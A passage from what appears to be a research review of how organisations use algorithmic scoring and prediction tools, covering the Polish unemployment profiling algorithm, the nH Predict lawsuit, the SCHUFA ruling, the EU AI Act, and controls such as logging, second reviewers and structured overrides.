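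In another experiment, accepting an AI's advice protected doctors only when it recommended standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults about a doctor whose patient came to harm. An AI had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting advice to give standard care. A doctor who rejected advice to give unusual care, and gave standard care instead, got no similar benefit.

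Participants in these studies read short descriptions on their own, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and argue with one another, any of which could change the result. The experiments also didn't examine the inputs, so they don't show how a jury would treat an officer who picked the closest box when the right option was missing, or whether it would matter that she had reported the missing option beforehand.

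### Laws written for machines

Politicians and senior officials can adapt a decision before any worker sees a case. Under Denmark's policy of "digital-ready" legislation, ministries must explain in each bill how it follows the policy's principles and how implementing it would affect public bodies. The digitalisation agency then checks these explanations. In principle, this makes it clear who is responsible for each choice.

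Plesner and Justesen (2022), in *The Double Darkness of Digitalization*, drew on 19 interviews with public managers and with specialists such as lawyers and a data scientist, and found the work much less orderly. An agency manager thought the people drafting laws often felt digitalisation had nothing to do with them. A mathematician described repeated meetings with a representative of the political system to settle what a model should do, and said legal experts had no idea what happened inside such models. A legal adviser described a large system that produced legally incorrect results. The adviser thought the designers hadn't wanted this but had assumed the suppliers or the legal department had it under control.

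Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2024), in *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms*, describe a similar gap between a tool's designers and its users. Designers set general rules in advance, while users know the exceptions from experience. Responsibility for some cases is left undefined, and each side believes the other is responsible for them. For example, the form's designer might expect the officer to deal with anything unusual, such as the father losing the sofa on Friday, while the officer might expect the form to cover whatever matters.

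### The legal criteria in the Polish algorithm

In Poland, documents show who made many of the choices behind an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three profiles. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, compared the algorithm with the law it was supposed to apply. The statute required only that help be "appropriate" to a person's "needs", and a ministerial regulation listed fifteen factors to consider without weighting them. The algorithm set the possible answers, the points and the cut-offs, and the order of events suggests that the algorithm shaped the law more than the reverse.

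| Date | Algorithm | Law |
|---|---|---|
| June 2012 | Work begins | |
| January 2013 | First version, with questions and points | |
| July 2013 | Trial begins in 24 job centres | Draft statute published |
| December 2013 | Final questionnaire and formula | Draft regulation with fifteen factors published |
| March to May 2014 | | Parliament passes the statute and the minister issues the regulation |
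| 2015 | Ministry changes the target shares | |

Staff from the ministry and eight job centres chose the questions and set the initial points through discussion. A statistician joined later, mainly to adjust the formula so that 20 per cent of unemployed people would fall into the first profile, 60 per cent into the second and 20 per cent into the third. Neither parliament nor the public knew about these targets. The ministry later changed them to 15, 70 and 15 per cent, and estimated that the change would affect the classification of hundreds of thousands of people.

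The ministry had a practical reason for the targets. Before the reform, around 90 per cent of unemployed people belonged to groups with priority for help, but in 2011 fewer than 13 per cent received any. The formula cut the number who could apply, so the ministry didn't have to find more money or ask parliament to take rights away. Some of the people who built it saw it as a way around laws they couldn't change, such as the rule giving free health insurance to anyone who registered as unemployed.

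The questionnaire counted willingness to work without a contract as a sign of readiness for work, although Polish labour law requires employers to put the terms of employment in writing. A counsellor who ticked that answer applied a standard that parliament had never approved, and she couldn't see how many points the answer was worth.

Researchers had warned that programmers and statisticians would gain this kind of power without being accountable for it. Here the ministry made the main decisions, with help from job centre staff. The case for holding the ministry responsible is strong because it had the control and the knowledge, and writing the regulation was its job.

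The Danish interviews support the view that adapting decisions to machines spreads responsibility among so many people that nobody can trace it. The Polish documents support the opposite view, since officials had to assign a number to each answer and researchers could later see those choices. The European bank's record of every scoring trial also made loan officers' choices visible.

Each view seems right about different people. Software automatically records what a worker enters, but not the meetings where managers choose the fields. In Poland, researchers could reconstruct how officials had made the scoring rules only after the ministry agreed to release internal reports. The worker is therefore the easiest person to trace, which makes her more likely to become the moral crumple zone.

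### The dispute over nH Predict

The parties to an American lawsuit disagree about whether doctors or a tool called nH Predict made the decisions. naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, built nH Predict to estimate how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) cites reporting by the health news outlet STAT that naviHealth gave staff a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length. Staff who missed the target reportedly risked discipline. Potter is a critic of the insurance industry, and no court has ruled on whether this account is accurate.

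If it is, managers changed the question that staff had to answer. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1 per cent is less than five hours. If the 1 per cent were an average over many patients, individual stays could vary more, but staff would still have a reason to ask how to end a stay on time rather than whether the patient could manage at home. The predictions would also look more accurate than they were, because staff would be making the stays match them.

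The families who sued in November 2023 allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to deny care in breach of its insurance agreements. The often-quoted "90 per cent error rate" comes from their complaint, where they say that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed their denials and that about 90 per cent of those appeals succeeded. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so we can't tell from these figures how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong.

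A judge let part of the case proceed on 13 February 2025 (Law360, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*). Federal law ruled out several claims, but the contract claims survived (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). UnitedHealth's documents had told customers that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and the question is whether the company kept to that.

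The same order, dated 9 March 2026, requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions, and on the pay and evaluation of staff who recommend care. Those records could show how much control the staff had. The order defers the question of whether the tool made coverage decisions. UnitedHealth calls the idea that it did a "faulty premise", and UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, denies any liability.

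Three days earlier, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) had allowed the company to amend its defence. In its *Defendants’ Motion to Amend* (2026), UnitedHealth Group had asked to add the filed-rate doctrine, which restricts lawsuits that would in effect change rates filed with a regulator. The court also told both sides to propose new deadlines. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave the families until 31 December 2026 to seek class-action status and required the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may since have moved. As of early September 2026, the court had neither certified a class nor found that UnitedHealth broke its agreements.

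### When a score counts as a decision

Under EU law, how much weight people give a score can determine who made the decision. The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have serious effects on a person. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only supplied scores and that the banks made the decisions. On 7 December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

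The Court wanted to prevent a gap in protection, in which SCHUFA could say that it decided nothing and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. The ruling doesn't ban such scores, since the GDPR allows automated decisions in some circumstances, with safeguards. But under the ruling, a change in how workers use their judgement can change the legal position of the company that supplies the score. The supplier may be making the decision if bank staff refuse nearly everyone with a low score, but may only be giving advice if they weigh the score against other evidence and often depart from it.

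The EU AI Act puts duties on organisations before anything goes wrong. For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together, these articles cover much of the knowledge and control a person needs to be fairly held responsible. If a city named the housing officer as overseer but forbade her to depart from the ranking, it would not have given her the authority the Act requires.

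Article 26 also requires an organisation that controls the input data to ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This may not help the father. The city controls what its officers enter, but the supplier may control the list of four options, and the article doesn't clearly require a form to have an option for every situation.

The Act's high-risk uses include credit scoring and deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits. However, the Act isn't meant to cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. A scorecard whose weights officials chose by hand, like the Polish formula, could therefore fall outside the Act, although it can affect people as much as a system that learned its weights from data.

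The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for uses such as credit scoring and public benefits, until 2 December 2027 at the latest. A city therefore can't rely on the date in the 2024 text without checking for amendments. The SCHUFA ruling doesn't depend on that timetable, because it interprets a data protection law that has applied since 2018.

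## How organisations can arrange the use of such tools

Even if the law requires a city to give its housing officer authority over a ranking, the city still has to decide who fills in the fields, when she sees the score and what she can do if she disagrees with it. These choices affect how she adapts. If overriding a score requires a written justification and changing a field takes two seconds, she will probably change the field instead.

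### Adding a tool to one task or rebuilding the process

A city can give its officer a ranking tool and leave the rest of her work unchanged, or it can redesign the whole process of allocating flats around the tool. Amaya and Holweg, in *Using algorithms to improve knowledge work*, compared these approaches in four areas of a multinational energy firm. They held 55 interviews over two years and followed seven projects, one of which took two attempts. In four of the eight attempts, the firm replaced people with an algorithm in a single task, and in the other four it also redesigned the steps around that task.

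| Area | Project | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business services | Signing up credit card customers | Whole process | Took a couple of days instead of about 30 |
| Business services | Locking and unlocking customers' cards | Whole process | Faster and cheaper |
| Maintenance | Weekly repair schedule | Single task | Faster |
| Internal audit | Finding anomalies in transactions | Single task | Faster, and covered every transaction instead of a sample |
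| Internal audit | Risk summaries for directors | Single task | Failed |
| Drilling | Optimising drilling, first attempt | Single task | Failed |
| Drilling | Optimising drilling, second attempt | Whole process | Cheaper |
| Drilling | Calibrating a small test fracture in an offshore well | Whole process | Faster and less risky |

The credit card team gained a lot by questioning a step that software could not speed up. Faster credit checks would still have left customers waiting for a plastic card, so the team let them load a digital one onto their phones.

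The auditors who wanted risk summaries condensed about 50 audit reports for the firm's directors every quarter. They kept this process as it was and asked an outside company to automate it. The software could not distinguish "CoW", meaning Control of Work, from the animal, and it performed poorly because engineers and accountants used different vocabularies. Its summaries highlighted the wrong risks. The results improved once the team separated operational audits from the others, which suggests that the auditors should have reorganised the reports first. Amaya and Holweg think earlier success with automating single tasks had led the auditors to try the same approach where it didn't fit.

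All four redesigns succeeded, compared with two of the four single-task attempts. This is weak evidence that redesign works better, because if two of the eight attempts had failed at random, both would have been single-task attempts 21 per cent of the time. The areas also chose their own approach, and the drilling engineers had learned from their first attempt when they made their second.

The interviews contain more about learning. Making the weekly repair schedule used to take about four days and a lot of negotiation. After the software took over, maintenance workers admitted that they no longer understood how to make a schedule without it, and some worried about what would happen if the one person who could run it left. The drilling engineers also could no longer learn by calibrating wells themselves, but they built a simulator to practise on. All four redesigns, but only one of the single-task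 projects, led the area to change how people learned and checked their knowledge.

The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb make a theoretical argument for redesigning whole systems. They argue that better predictions lead people to vary decisions they used to keep fixed, which causes trouble for anyone who relied on them staying the same. Suppose a shelter has always opened 20 beds a night, and a forecasting tool now lets it open between 10 and 30. A kitchen that still cooks for 20 will waste food on some nights and run out on others. The shelter could keep a large freezer so the kitchen doesn't depend on the number of beds, or it could send the kitchen the forecast. The freezer makes the tool easier to add, but sharing the forecast may save more.

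The way an organisation divides jobs can limit how much it gains from an algorithm. *The Algorithm and the Org Chart* draws on ten months of observation at an online retailer whose buyers each chose stock for a narrow segment, such as men's denim. A new algorithm recommended better plans when it could plan across segments. For example, it could pick out masculine styles for female customers, which buyers had missed because each worked on a single segment. The company began to reconsider how it divided the work.

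However, "better" means better on the measures the algorithm was optimising. Companies give each buyer a small segment because one person can consider only so many options. A buyer who receives a plan for the whole department may be unable to tell whether it makes sense. The fieldwork also appears to be the same as Valentine and Hinds's, so it probably doesn't count as a second case.

A redesign of the housing officer's work could start with the telephone call. The city could have her ask every household when it must leave its current accommodation, and use the answers to decide whom she meets first. She would then learn about a Friday deadline before the ranking ran. Because the city would be changing her steps openly and for every household, she would not have to improvise for the few whose problems she happened to discover.

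### Limiting what an opaque tool can do

Floridi's envelope changes a machine's surroundings so that the machine can function in them. An organisation can also use an envelope to limit what a model does when nobody can fully explain the model. Asatiani, Malo and colleagues (2021), in *Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence*, studied this at the Danish Business Authority, an agency of about 700 people that keeps a register of roughly 809,000 companies. The authority wanted the accuracy of models such as neural networks but had to be able to justify its decisions. Asatiani and colleagues call its solution sociotechnical because it relied on staff and procedures as well as software, and they describe it using five limits that the philosopher Scott Robbins had proposed.

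The boundary determines which cases reach the model. One of the authority's models checks whether a document has a signature. An outside tester gave it a picture of a wooden toy animal, and the model classified the picture as a signed document. The authority added a filter that lets through only images of paper documents. The authority also builds many small models that run separately, so a mistake in one is less likely to spread to the others.

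To control the training data, the authority doesn't let models learn from new cases on their own. Data scientists retrain them from time to time with help from case workers. This takes a lot of staff time, and the models get out of date in between, but it gives people a chance to notice when conditions have changed. One case worker remembered a wave of fraud among bakeries. A model trained on those cases might still flag bakeries after the people behind the fraud had moved on to flowers or computers.

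Organisations can limit a model's inputs to improve their quality. One tool for reading identity documents gave poor results because people photographed the documents at odd angles and in bad light. The data scientists made the tool more reliable by rotating the images.

Limits on outputs restrict what a model may produce and how its output is used. The signature model only estimates the likelihood that a document is signed, and a case worker checks the document before rejecting it. If the company asks why, the case worker can say that she looked and found no signature, without having to explain a neural network. For some models, case workers can also change the threshold for a warning or "mute" the model if they find it useless.

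The last limit is on the tool's role, the purposes for which people may use it. Asatiani and colleagues saw no discussion of this at the authority, probably because regulations already fixed each system's purpose. A housing tool would need such a limit. For example, the city could forbid other agencies from using the father's score of 71 to decide how much support he gets after moving in.

These limits restrict the tool rather than the worker, so they avoid some of the problems of restrictive software. But the signature model is an easy case because a person can check its answer in seconds. A human check is a much weaker safeguard when a tool predicts something that hasn't happened yet. The officer, for example, can't tell whether 71 is right by looking at the father.

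The Danish evidence comes from one agency, and the study doesn't compare error rates with and without the limits. The agency half funded one researcher's doctoral post, which gave the team excellent access but made it less independent. Asatiani and colleagues advise organisations to try hard to find a model that people can understand before trying to set limits on one they can't, since an understandable model is often accurate enough.

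### Recording attempts and separating data entry from pay

Limits on the tool do little to stop workers choosing inputs to get the result they want. Organisations can raise the risk of being caught by recording every scoring attempt, including the first, and having someone read the log. In the earlier example of a loan officer at a cut-off, if each point added to a score raises that risk by 3 percentage points instead of 1, the band of altered cases narrows from 5 points to 2.

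Logs are useful for detecting this behaviour. At the European bank with unlimited scoring trials, researchers used the stored attempts to identify a group of loans at the cut-off that defaulted unusually often. But most officers there didn't know about the log, so the study can't show whether a log deters people who do. An officer who expects a manager to count her attempts might work out the figures on paper and enter them once, or hesitate to correct an honest mistake. A bank could reduce both problems by asking for a supporting document whenever a change moves an applicant over the cut-off, however many attempts it took.

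Another control is not to let people enter the figures if they profit from an approval. The bank could take income straight from payroll records or have a clerk on a fixed salary enter it, since she would have no financial reason to alter it. This is slower, and it loses soft information because the clerk has never met the customer. The evidence for this control is mostly indirect. Paying loan officers by volume led to inflated ratings in India and to worse loans in the experiment that Agarwal and Ben-David studied.

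### A second reviewer

A bank can also keep its sales bonuses and have someone else check the risky cases. Berg (2014), in *Playing the devil's advocate*, analysed 76,372 mortgage applications to a major European bank between February 2008 and September 2011. Loan officers, whose pay depended on volume, entered the data. Software then produced a rating from 1 (best) to 12 (worst) and calculated the loan as a percentage of the property's value. The officers could approve the safer combinations of the two figures themselves. Riskier ones went to a risk manager, who had a fixed salary and never spoke to the customer.

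In one case, the risk manager rejected applicants who wanted to buy an old house that clearly needed repairs, which they hadn't budgeted for and couldn't have afforded. The loan officer had a strong incentive to overlook this.

In May 2009 the bank began sending more applications to risk managers. From then on, loans for 90 to 100 per cent of a property's value needed a review if they were rated 6 or worse. Of the loans rated 5, which needed no review, 4.36 per cent defaulted within two years. Loans rated 6 should have been riskier, but only 2.54 per cent defaulted. Before the rule changed, default rates had not dropped between these ratings. Berg estimated the effect in several ways and concluded that review reduced defaults by more than half.

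Loan officers might have altered their entries to keep weak applications away from the risk managers, which would have made the unreviewed loans look worse. Berg could check this because the bank had kept the first figures the officers entered. Correcting for manipulation with those figures reduced the estimated effect only slightly, from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points. Organisations can therefore also use a log to check for manipulation, even if it doesn't deter anyone.

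Review has a cost for the bank in lost business and for some customers in lost homes. Only 28 per cent of applications that needed review ended in a loan, compared with 43 per cent of the others. Risk managers approved about 80 per cent of the applications they saw. Suppose 5 per cent of those applicants would have defaulted without a review, and that the rate among approved applicants is 2.5 per cent. The rejected fifth must then have had a default rate of 15 per cent, because

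0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 15 = 5.

The rejections probably made financial sense, even though about 85 per cent of the people rejected would not have defaulted within two years. The other 15 per cent amount to a default rate of about 7.5 per cent a year. The bank expected to recover about 69 per cent of the money when such a loan defaulted, so it would have lost roughly 2.3 per cent a year on the rejected applicants, more than its margin of about 1 per cent.

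Berg attributes the benefit to the opposing incentives of the two jobs, like those of a prosecutor and a defence lawyer in court. Review helped as much with experienced loan officers as with inexperienced ones, so the risk managers' own experience probably doesn't explain the benefit. But risk managers differed from loan officers in pay, duties and distance from the customer, and the study can't separate the effects of these differences. Workers may also adapt to the reviewer. Berg cites research by Brown and colleagues in which loan officers responded to such controls by inflating their soft information.

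### Overrides and stated reasons

Reviewers help when workers want the wrong result, but when the tool is wrong, workers need a way to override it openly. Many organisations allow this if the worker gives a reason. In theory, writing the reason makes the worker reconsider, and designers can learn from the collected reasons what the tool lacks. If ten officers write that a family had to leave within a week, the city learns that the tool needs a sixth field to record such deadlines.

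Requiring people to justify departures from a tool can backfire, however. Polish counsellors had to justify overriding the tool, and Grant Thornton's auditors had to justify large departures from theirs, but neither had to justify the inputs they chose. It was therefore easier to adjust the inputs until the tool gave the desired result than to disagree with it openly.

A better rule would make overriding the score take about as long as entering a false figure. Suppose an override takes the officer fifteen minutes and a false entry takes one. The city could cut the override to three minutes by providing a short list of common reasons and a box for anything else. It could then require the same three minutes for any entry she changes after seeing the score. She would no longer save time by changing an entry to hide her disagreement, although she could still save time by entering a convenient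 figure at the start.

How managers respond to overrides also matters. Some workers in Allegheny County followed high scores against their own judgement because they knew that analysts were counting their overrides. The Danish authority treated disagreement more as a sign that the model was faulty. When case workers muted one model because its output was useless, the data scientists took it down and retrained it. A city that wants honest reasons could also ask officers to explain a random sample of the cases in which they followed the ranking, so that they could not count on avoiding questions by agreeing with it.

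An override rule can apply in one direction only. For most of its highest-scoring reports, Allegheny requires a supervisor's agreement not to investigate, but staff don't need that agreement to investigate a low-scoring report. This suits a county that considers a missed case much worse than a needless visit, though it will also produce more visits, whether or not the scores are right.

### Adjusting a forecast within limits

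Some workers refuse to use a tool if they can't change its answers. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether giving people a little control would make them more willing to use one. In three of the four main experiments, participants predicted how high school students had done in a maths test, and in the other they ranked American states by number of airline passengers. More accurate forecasts earned a larger bonus. Participants learned a statistical model's average error. In the three experiments below, most then had to choose between using the model's forecasts and relying on their own.

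| Share who chose the model | Could not change it | Could adjust every forecast slightly | Could change 10 of 20 forecasts freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores, 288 people | 32% | 76% (by up to 10 points) | 73% |
| Airline passengers, 1,040 people | 47% | 75% (by up to 5 ranks) | 77% |
| Test scores, 816 people | 47% | 71% (10 points), 71% (5 points), 68% (2 points) | – |

People were far more willing to use a model when they could adjust its forecasts, and the size of the permitted adjustment made no detectable difference. Those allowed to move a forecast by 10 points moved it by about 5 on average. People who could adjust the forecasts were also more accurate than those who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, mainly because more of them used the model.

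Limiting the size of each change worked better than limiting the number of changes. In the airline experiment, people who could change ten forecasts by any amount did no better than people who could change none, partly because some made large changes that hurt their accuracy.

These results are strong for the situation that Dietvorst and colleagues studied, but the participants saw only information that the model had already used. The best policy was therefore to leave its forecasts alone, and a tight limit on changes did no harm. The housing officer has information that the model lacks, because she knows about Friday. If the father is seven points short of a flat and she can add only five, the limit stops her from making the change that her knowledge justifies, and she may go back to editing the months.

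The participants also earned more for being accurate. But a loan officer who earned a bonus for volume and could adjust scores by up to five points would probably add all five for every applicant between 55 and 60, which would in effect lower the bank's cut-off from 60 to 55.

### Asking for private information separately

The officer's knowledge about Friday would be more useful if the form asked for it directly. In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong propose that organisations ask people how much an algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it doesn't use, rather than feed those people's own forecasts into the algorithm. They call the answer the private information adjustment, and prove in simplified models that, because people make random errors, this adjustment is more useful than a direct forecast.

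Suppose the city wants to predict how many days a household has before it runs out of places to stay. The true number is *a* + *b*, where *a* is what the five fields predict and *b* is the effect of facts that only the officer knows. If she gives her own forecast, she has to estimate both parts, and her answer is

*a* + *u* + *b* + *v*,

where *u* is her error in judging the five fields and *v* is her error in judging the private facts. The tool already knows *a*, so the city can subtract it, but this leaves *b* + *u* + *v*. If she gives only the adjustment, the city gets *b* + *v*. With independent errors that are typically 8 days for *u* and 6 days for *v*, the direct forecast misses by √(8² + 6²) = 10 days and the adjustment by 6. An officer who never made mistakes about the five fields would do equally well with either question.

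The question also addresses people's tendency, hypothesised in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they know anything extra. Suppose the officer always gives her own prediction a weight of 30 per cent. The tool predicts 60 days for the father, and she knows it is 5. Her average is 43.5 days, which is far too long. For another family, about whom she knows nothing extra, the tool predicts 60 days and she guesses 80. Averaging gives 66, which only adds noise to the tool's prediction. If she were asked for adjustments instead, she could answer −55 for the father and 0 for the other family.

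She can avoid counting a fact twice only if she knows what the tool uses. The city could print the five fields beside the question and ask her to name the fact behind any adjustment. This would also preserve her honest count of the father's months without a home, so another agency could still use it.

The city could test whether the adjustments contain information by comparing households with identical records. If those that officers marked as urgent lose their accommodation sooner than the others, the officers know something that the fields don't record. The comparison should include only households that didn't get a flat, since getting a flat changes the outcome.

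Asking workers separately for what they know does not make them honest. A loan officer who wants a sale can write that the customer seems reliable as easily as she can delete a debt from the tool's input. The method suits workers who want the right answer but have nowhere to record what they know. Where workers have something to gain, it also needs a reviewer or a log.

### People who translate predictions

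Some organisations put a person between the tool and the people who act on it. Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, in *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*, followed the Dutch police for 31 months as the force introduced an algorithm to predict where and when crimes would occur. Intelligence officers were responsible for explaining its predictions to police managers. They began as messengers who passed the predictions on, then became interpreters, and finally curators who decided what the managers received.

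The intelligence officers couldn't see how the algorithm had reached its predictions, so they had little to translate. They began replacing those predictions with their own judgement. The managers understood the algorithm even less, so they couldn't easily notice this.

The officers' judgement may have been better than the algorithm's. They knew about policing and could discard a prediction that made no sense, and the study doesn't show which predicted crime more accurately. But managers who think they are acting on a statistical forecast may give an officer's opinion more weight than they would if they knew whose it was. The same thing happens when a bank receives a credit rating that reflects what the loan officer wanted. Keeping the original prediction beside the translated version would let managers see where the two differ and the force check later which was right.

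### Workflows built with language models

None of the projects at the energy firm used a modern language model, and the Danish interviews ended in 2020. Their lessons still partly apply to chatbots, but an organisation has fewer ways to limit a language model. The supplier has usually trained the model, so the housing office can't choose the training data. The office can still keep to one version, test any new version on old cases before switching, and decide which files the model receives. The boundary on what the tool is used for is harder to enforce, because an officer can type any question.

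The city could copy the signature check for outputs. If the model had to quote the passage behind each statement in its summary, the officer could confirm in seconds that a shelter worker wrote that the father must leave on Friday. This would catch invented facts, but if the summary omitted the Friday deadline, she would have no passage to check and would have to read the file herself to notice. Having the model answer a list of standard questions, including one about deadlines, would make omissions less likely.

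Recent research supports building such a list with the people who do the work. In *Closing the Gaps on Inscrutability*, Rinta-Kahila, Asadi Someh and colleagues (2025) use three case studies of AI projects to examine how data scientists and experts in a field combine their knowledge. They look for three gaps: between the model and its user's understanding, between the model and reality, and between the user's understanding and reality. In the housing office, the officer may not know what raises a score, the score may leave out deadlines, and she may be wrong about which relatives put families up for longest. Explaining the model to her closes only the first gap. To close the others, she has to explain her work to the data scientists, and they all have to compare their beliefs with what happened to the families.

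Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe how project teams can do this, but their findings concern machine learning in general. The closest experimental evidence on language models comes from a negotiation study by Ma and colleagues, in which participants asked a chatbot broader questions when they had a structured sheet to fill in. Each participant used the sheet only once. An officer using the same sheet for the hundredth time might fill it in without thinking, and only a study inside a working office could show whether this happens.

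### The designs compared

Most of these designs address one kind of adaptation and leave others open, so an organisation will usually need more than one.

| Design | Adaptation it addresses | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the process around the tool | Workers improvising new steps, loss of learning | Weak: eight attempts at one firm, which chose its own approach each time |
| Limits on inputs, outputs, training data and role | Use of the tool on cases it can't handle | Weak to moderate: one detailed case without measured error rates |
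| Logging every scoring attempt | Working backward | Strong for detecting it, little on deterring it |
| Separating data entry from sales pay | Working backward for a bonus | Moderate but indirect: several studies show harm from volume pay |
| Second reviewer with different incentives | Favourable inputs and one-sided judgement | Strong at one bank, though the role of pay is uncertain |
| Overrides with stated reasons | Hidden changes to inputs when the tool is wrong | Weak: can encourage hidden changes if overriding takes more effort |
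| Adjustments within limits | Refusing to use the tool | Strong in experiments where people had no private information |
| Private information as a separate input | Bending the score to include a missing fact | Strong in theory for workers who want an accurate answer |
| A person who translates predictions | Misreading an opaque output | One long field study, which found that translators substituted their own judgement |
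| Language model with quoted passages and standard questions | Accepting invented facts, forgetting to ask | Weak: mostly inference from other tools and one short experiment |
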